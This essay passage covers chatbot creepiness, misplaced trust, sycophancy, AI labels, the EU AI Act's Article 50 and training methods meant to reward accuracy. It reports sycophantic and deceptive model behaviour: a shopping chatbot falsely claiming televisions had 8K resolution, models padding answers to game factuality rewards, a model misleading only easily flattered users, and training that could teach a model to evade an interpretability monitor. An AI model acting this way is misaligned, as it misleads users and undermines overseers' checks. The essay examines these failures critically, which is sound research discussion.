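The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect whether people thought they were right or would try to repair the relationship. The content of the feedback on their behaviour, however, had a large effect.

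A friendlier tone alone may not make bad advice more persuasive, which is fairly good news for a developer who wants to make a chatbot less creepy. But it is difficult to change the tone without changing the content. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained also agreed more with false beliefs, and that agreement could mislead users even if they ignored the tone.

### When people trust too little

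People also ignore good advice, which has to be weighed against this evidence of misplaced trust. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had also seen the model outperform a human forecaster. Marianne Promberger and Jonathan Baron found in 2006 that people were less willing to accept a recommendation about a medical operation from a computer program than from a doctor.

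People still trust advice less when they think it comes from an AI. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. The AI label lowered trust in the adviser's ability by 0.56 points and trust in its integrity by 1.09 points. The second drop is larger than the gain from flattery in any of the experiments.

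Some of this distrust may be reasonable. If AI models side with users more often than people do, a label saying that an AI wrote the reply is relevant to how much to trust it. But although people trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, its flattery changed their judgments about as much as when they thought a person had. Measuring only their reported trust would have suggested that they relied on the AI too little, even though their judgments suggested that they relied on it too much.

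People may also reject good advice for reasons other than creepiness. Participants in the 2015 research lost confidence in the forecasts after seeing errors, although the forecasts were not eerie. Making a chatbot more pleasant would help only people who ignore it because it unsettles them, and no study described here measures how many people do.

Whether the extra reliance does more good than harm depends on how accurate the system is compared with its users. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of questions of some kind, and a user alone is right on 70%. She finds the chatbot creepy and follows it on 75% of the questions, regardless of whether its answer is right, and answers the rest herself. She will be right on 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85% of all the questions.

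If the chatbot becomes pleasant enough that she follows it 95% of the time, and its accuracy stays the same, she will be right 89% of the time. Her overreliance rises, because she accepts more of its wrong answers than before, but she is better off. If the change lowers the chatbot's accuracy by 7.4 points, she will be right only 82% of the time. She breaks even if accuracy falls by about 4.2 points.

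The calculation assumes that her unease is unrelated to whether the chatbot is wrong. If she mostly ignored the creepy version when it was wrong, she would lose more by trusting the pleasant one. For example, suppose the 25% of questions on which she ignored it included all its mistakes, and she is as good at those questions as at any others. She would then have been right on 92.5% of all questions with the creepy version, and the pleasant version would make her worse off even if it were just as accurate. A company that knows only that people are using its chatbot more cannot tell which of these cases it is in.

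### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would extend the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed by varying how creepy a chatbot is as well as how accurate it is, and recording what people do with its advice. The table gives invented percentages of advice followed, to illustrate what each of three explanations would predict.

| Explanation | Creepy, accurate | Creepy, inaccurate | Pleasant, accurate | Pleasant, inaccurate |
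|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepiness is a useful warning | 80 | 55 | 90 | 88 |
| Creepiness is a false alarm | 60 | 58 | 90 | 88 |
| Users judge the answers themselves | 85 | 60 | 88 | 63 |

If users judge the answers themselves, the AI's manner matters little because they can recognise bad advice. The result could well differ between tasks, so the questions should include some that users can check and some they can't.

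The researchers should start with models that are strange without being told to be. If they told a model to act strangely, as Kishnani did, its strangeness would be unrelated to its mistakes, and creepiness would look like a false alarm because of the experiment's design. They could then train one copy of each model on comparisons in which people chose the less creepy answer, and another copy on ordinary comparisons, to separate the effect of reducing creepiness from the effect of further training.

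Participants should give their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, and should earn money if their final answer is right. The researchers could then calculate overreliance and underreliance for each version, and collect ratings of creepiness and trust. They should also measure each version's accuracy directly, since training might change it. Alipour and colleagues recommend following people through several real interactions, which would show whether unease fades before users have learned anything about the system's reliability.

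Such a study would have to be large. In the first row of the table, worsening the model lowers reliance by 25 points for the creepy version and 2 points for the pleasant one, a difference of 23 points, but a real difference might be smaller. If people follow about 70% of the advice, researchers would need roughly 660 independent decisions for each of the four versions, or about 2,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. With one decision per person, the study would need only slightly more people than the flattery experiments had.

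## Reducing unease without hiding what the system is

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers will keep making systems less creepy without knowing what users lose as a result. They can do this by changing how a system behaves, revealing more about it, or changing only the impression it gives.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to recommend running shoes, and it suggests a cushioned pair because of her knee operation. She mentioned the operation once, eight months earlier, in a conversation about travel insurance. She didn't know the assistant had kept that detail, and now she wonders what else it has kept and who can read it.

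The developer could change the assistant's behaviour, by making it delete personal details after a month or ask permission before using them. The developer could also reveal more, by adding a note under the recommendation showing which conversation the detail came from, what else the assistant has stored and how to delete it. Or the developer could change only the impression the assistant gives. The assistant might say that it hopes her knee is healing well, so that the remark seems thoughtful. It might also recommend the cushioned shoes without giving a reason. She would then feel no unease, although the assistant would still have the record and be using it.

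Revealing more could upset her at first, because she might open the list and find two years of remarks about her health and her marriage. But creepiness comes from uncertainty, and she would now know exactly what she objected to and have a way to act on it. Alejandro accepted the researchers' recording device for a similar reason.

Whether a change fixes a problem or hides it depends on what bothered the user. If a user only dislikes being reminded of old conversations, an assistant that stops mentioning them has solved her problem. If she objects to the assistant keeping a record of them, the same change hides the record from her. A developer who knows only that users find the memory feature creepy can't tell whether the change fixes the problem or hides it.

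Memory can also charm people. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, count it among the features that make chatbots seem to care, along with an affirming tone and text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing. They base this on earlier research and on an audit in which one of them gave six chatbots the same ten prompts, so they didn't measure how users react. They may also be wrong to call the gradual text a pretence. Their reason is that the full answer is usually ready almost at once, but a language model produces text piece by piece, so gradual display can show the model's real speed, though an artificial delay would be a pretence.

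### What an AI label tells people

The simplest thing a developer can reveal is that the system is an AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested how revealing this affects how people feel towards a conversation partner. The 492 participants, all students in Germany, spent about 15 minutes taking turns with a partner to answer questions by text. Some were given small talk and others personal questions, such as what they value most in a friendship. The researchers had collected the partners' replies in advance, either from real students or from PaLM 2, an older Google model that wrote as six invented students. Afterwards, participants chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

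When participants believed they were talking to a person, they felt closer to the AI, PaLM 2, (4.48 out of 9) than to the real students (3.85) after personal questions. With small talk there was no significant difference. The AI's replies contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and people felt closer to partners who revealed more. The memories in its replies were fictional, so these participants felt close to someone who didn't exist.

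Other participants were told that their partner was an AI before they answered the personal questions. They felt less close to their partner than participants who were told it was a person (3.72 on average, compared with 4.17), and they wrote shorter answers. The published averages imply that their closeness score was about 3.7 whether an AI or a student had actually written the replies. The label therefore seems to have removed the AI's advantage, as the paper's full title states. But the label did not lower closeness significantly more for the AI's replies than for the students' (p = 0.155), so it may simply have lowered closeness to both.

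A label can lower users' trust without making it better calibrated. Suppose users follow 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and a label reduces both figures to 70%. They now accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones, and they are no better at telling them apart. Kleinert and colleagues can't say whether this happens, because their results are about closeness rather than trust. They included a trust game with real money, but left it out of their analysis because nearly half the participants handed over the maximum.

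In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts with pictures made by a person or an AI. Labelling the AI pictures reduced belief in the false claims they accompanied, as lawmakers hope. It also reduced belief in true claims with AI pictures and increased belief in false claims with human-made pictures. People had used the label as a guide to truth, although it only shows how the picture was made.

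*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a source label identifies an item's category but gives no evidence about the item itself. A chatbot's label is the same for its best and worst answers, so it can't help users decide which ones to check. It can still correct a mistake about what the chatbot is. A user who learns that no student is sharing a treasured memory with her knows something important, even if it doesn't help her judge the advice that follows.

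Labelling a message as AI-generated may have little effect on how much it influences people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages persuaded people almost equally well whether they were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on flattery, people trusted an adviser less when it was labelled as an AI but were swayed by it about as much.

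The effect also depends on what else people expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which identical Airbnb host profiles were trusted less when attributed to an AI, but only if people believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. If the same holds for chatbots, reminding people that they are talking to an AI may have little effect on trust in an app where every reply comes from one.

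Developers also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after those others disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. A company that is open about its AI may therefore lose customers to one that is not. A law that requires both companies to disclose removes that disadvantage.

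### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains such a rule. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies must design systems that talk directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. Companies can omit it where the fact would be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well-informed and observant, but the Commission wants them to interpret this exception narrowly. A bank whose telephone agent has a natural voice would therefore need to tell callers that the agent is an AI.

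Companies must also put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, with some exceptions such as source code. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish, and any AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

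The European Commission expects the notice to let people calibrate their trust. The experiments on labels support a weaker claim, that the notice can stop people from mistaking a machine for a person. Article 50 does not require a chatbot to reveal how often it is wrong or whether its developer trained it to be agreeable. The shopping assistant could comply by saying in its first message that it is an AI, even if it brought up the knee operation eight months later. European data protection law gives the woman the right to ask what the company holds about her, but she would first have to suspect that it holds something.

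In one case, the required notice might even make a system creepier. Under Article 50, an organisation that uses AI to recognise people's emotions must tell them that the system is operating, but need not explain why. Someone who reads on a shop door that software is analysing her mood still doesn't know what the analysis is for. The creepiness questionnaire covers whether people know a device's purpose, so adding a sentence about the purpose to the notice would probably help.

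### Rating advice after the result is known

Developers can also change what training rewards. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly rating what she expects from the product, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, moved the rating to a later point. In their training, a simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products, decides whether to buy one and then learns whether it meets her needs. An AI judge waits until then to compare the chatbot's service with another version of it. Whether the product meets her needs depends on facts that the chatbot can't change by talking.

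They trained one copy of a small Llama model this way and another on ratings given straight after the conversation. Then 200 people used one or the other to shop for items with particular features, such as a television with 8K resolution. The benefit score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option.

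| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one had left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a model trained the same way as that chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while a model trained like the other chatbot acknowledged that none had it.

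Training the chatbot on later ratings also made customers' satisfaction a better guide to the quality of their purchases, without making them any less satisfied. Among customers who used this chatbot, those who were happier before learning the outcome tended to have made better purchases. There was no significant relationship among customers who used the other chatbot.

The method suits shopping because a television either has a given feature or doesn't, and the buyer soon finds out. For advice about a marriage or a career, the developer would need to simulate the next ten years, and the chatbot would learn any errors in the simulation. Liang and colleagues accept that long, complicated consequences will need a more elaborate method. They also used small models that were old by 2026 standards, and participants read replies generated in advance.

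### Rewarding accurate confidence

Someone choosing a television wants to know when the chatbot is unsure. A proper scoring rule can reward a model for saying so. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined one with a reward for correct answers. If q is the model's stated confidence, and A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = A − (q − A)²

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. Its average reward is

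p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q = p, and then equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

Some proper scoring rules can give a model a higher score for a wrong answer than for its best guess. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and which states 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The squared penalty avoids this because it never exceeds the point for a correct answer.

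Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it reached 63.0% accuracy, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. The combined reward shrank that gap to 3 points, while accuracy barely fell, to 62.1%.

The gain was smaller on six other sets of questions, where the gap was 21 points with the combined reward and 46 points with the ordinary one. Despite this improvement, a user would still be badly misled on unfamiliar topics. Developers would also have to stop later training on human ratings from undoing the improvement, since raters and reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) has since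 examined which combined rewards a model can exploit by misreporting its confidence. It notes that Damani and colleagues tried some such rewards and found no clear evidence that models exploited them in practice.

### Scoring accuracy separately from style

A single rating mixes accuracy with charm, so a charming wrong answer can outscore a correct one. A developer can prevent this by scoring accuracy separately and giving credit for style only to correct answers. In the earlier invented example, the model could give only a hedged correct answer, which scored 1, or a smooth wrong one, which scored 2, and training reduced its accuracy from 50% to about 27%. If the wrong answer gets no credit for smoothness, its score drops to 0, and the same amount of training raises accuracy to about 73%.

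This works only if the accuracy score really measures accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) proposes a reward for long answers with three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is how many of them a check supports. B is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if not. λ and μ weight the last two parts. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful.

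A model can raise this score by padding. An answer with four supported claims out of five gets 4/6, or 0.67, for precision. If the model adds five true but irrelevant claims, precision rises to 9/11, or 0.82, and the score for detail rises too, even though the original mistake remains. If the AI judge doesn't penalize the padding enough, the model is rewarded for making its error harder to find.

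This kind of padding does occur. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several such methods and finds that, for every method that produces long answers, about two fifths of those answers contain true claims that don't address the question. One reward built from the same components rose with the number of irrelevant claims because its relevance component contributed little. Other rewards favored brevity or a particular format. Separating accuracy from style therefore moves the problem to the accuracy score, where developers are more likely to notice it because a count of claims is easier to inspect than a general preference.

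### Evidence that does not depend on users' feelings

All of these training methods can fail without users noticing, so someone has to check the results by other means. Outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have an advantage over users because nobody trains the model to please them. They can ask the same question fifty times, or compare what an agent did with what it reported. They can also publish bad results that a company might withhold.

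Testers can miss a fault that affects few people. The model that Williams and colleagues trained misled only the 2% of simulated users who were easily flattered, and standard tests did not catch it. A tester who tried 20 randomly chosen user profiles would have about a one in three chance of including at least one of these users. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 150 profiles, and the tester would still have to recognise the bad advice. Testers can do better by deliberately choosing vulnerable users, but only if they have thought of the vulnerability.

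Researchers can also use interpretability tools to try to work out what a model is representing from the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If these tools worked perfectly, they could show when a model that calmly recommends a medicine internally represents the dose as wrong.

Methods for examining what happens inside a model do not work that well yet. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. His team is making more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already monitors its models in everyday use with systems based on these tools. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that misses some faults is still useful alongside other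 checks, particularly if those checks miss different faults.

A monitor could also lose its value in the same way as a user's unease. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off the monitor, the training may remove the fault or leave it in a form the monitor doesn't detect. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one test out of training.

Few users could run any of these checks, so most would have to rely on published results and the people who published them. That is still better than relying on the chatbot's manner, because a tester who approves a faulty model can be caught and lose their reputation, and a chatbot's friendly phrasing carries no such risk.

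### What developers say they want

The leading companies publish how they want their models to behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to be honest and tells them not to flatter users or always agree with them. A model may sympathise with a user's opinion but should not change its answer to a factual question because of that opinion.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and rules out even white lies. Claude may choose what to emphasise and say it with compassion, but it should not create a false impression. The constitution also says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and that people should want to return to Claude only for the reasons they return to a trusted person who cares about them.

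Both documents allow warmth and require honesty. Anthropic bans white lies, a habit that Ibrahim and colleagues suspect warm models pick up from human writing. OpenAI's rule on factual questions addresses a related fault, agreeing with users who state a false belief. Outsiders can test for this fault by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion.

Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. *FIGS* tested eight current models, including one from each company, and found that they were often sycophantic under ordinary instructions. But critics can hold a company to an aim it has published. If Claude tells a white lie, users can call this a failure by Anthropic's own standard, and Anthropic can't defend the lie as politeness.

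### Should an AI seem like a machine?

Some people think developers should stop trying to make AI seem caring at all. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued against "seemingly conscious AI" in the 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He uses the term for systems that show all the outward signs of consciousness but, in his view, aren't conscious. He fears that many people will believe these systems are conscious, grow attached to them and campaign for their rights. He wants companies to build AI that presents itself only as AI and doesn't claim to have feelings or desires.

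Suleyman objects to the appearance of an inner life, which leaves room for a pleasant manner. He co-founded the company that made Pi, a chatbot that advertises its emotional intelligence and is one of the six that Bhat and Long criticise. Bhat and Long go further than he does and object to phrases such as "I'm here for you", which Claude used with a user who said she was lonely, because the system has no presence to offer. They want interfaces to teach people what an AI is, and they regard simulated empathy without such honesty as a form of misinformation.

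Their argument appeals for the same reason as Mori's advice to build robots that are plainly machines, since it would remove both the mismatch and the mistaken identity. But a mechanical manner can also mislead people. Tone made little difference in the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and people often called the flattering models objective. Someone who expects a machine to be impartial may be less wary when a flat voice tells her she was right.

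There is also a case for friendliness. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, reviewed 22 studies of the ethics of human-like chatbots. Most were about risks, chiefly deception and overreliance, but some argued that a human manner can support people's autonomy and well-being and include those whom a formal interface would intimidate. For example, a man who is ashamed of his debts might describe them to a chatbot that seems kind but not to one that sounds like a bank form. The reviewers found little research that connects measured effects on users to specific advice for designers, so the evidence has not settled the matter.

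The two sides could agree on more than they do. "That sounds stressful" is a reasonable remark about the user's situation, and its truth doesn't depend on who says it, whereas "I was worried about you" is a claim about the chatbot. A developer could keep the first kind of sentence and drop the second, and the man with debts would probably still get most of the benefit. Sentences that fall between the two kinds are harder to judge. "I'm here for you" may mean only that the service is available at night, but a lonely person is unlikely to take it that way.

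In *Exploring Creepy Futures*, Ramirez Gomez and Stawarz (2025) suggest that designers might sometimes make technology creepy on purpose, to make people think about it. They mention EyeCam, a webcam with exaggerated human features built to make people reflect on surveillance. For their own experiment, one of them invented the Catonator, a tablet that produces a purple robotic copy of the owner's cat and drowns it when the owner has finished. The other spent a week in May 2025 imagining life with the Catonator.

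The designer had expected the drowning to be the creepy part, but the imagined owner ignored it and worried about whether the copy would escape on a train, whether it would smell right and whether her older cat would attack it. This was fiction written by two people, so it can't show how users in general would react. It illustrates how hard it is to make someone uneasy about a particular problem.

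EyeCam has a better claim to be useful, because the discomfort of being looked at by an eye corresponds to something the camera does. Strangeness added for its own sake would be no more informative than the flowery talk of Kishnani's odd chatbot. By this standard, the shopping assistant should keep a little of its creepiness. It could show the message "You told me about your knee operation in March, and I still have that conversation" next to a button to delete the conversation. Some users would, with good reason, find this unpleasant. Ramirez Gomez and Stawarz ask whether deliberate creepiness would make technology more honest or only desensitise people to its dangers, and a user who has seen the same notice a hundred times may well dismiss it without reading it.
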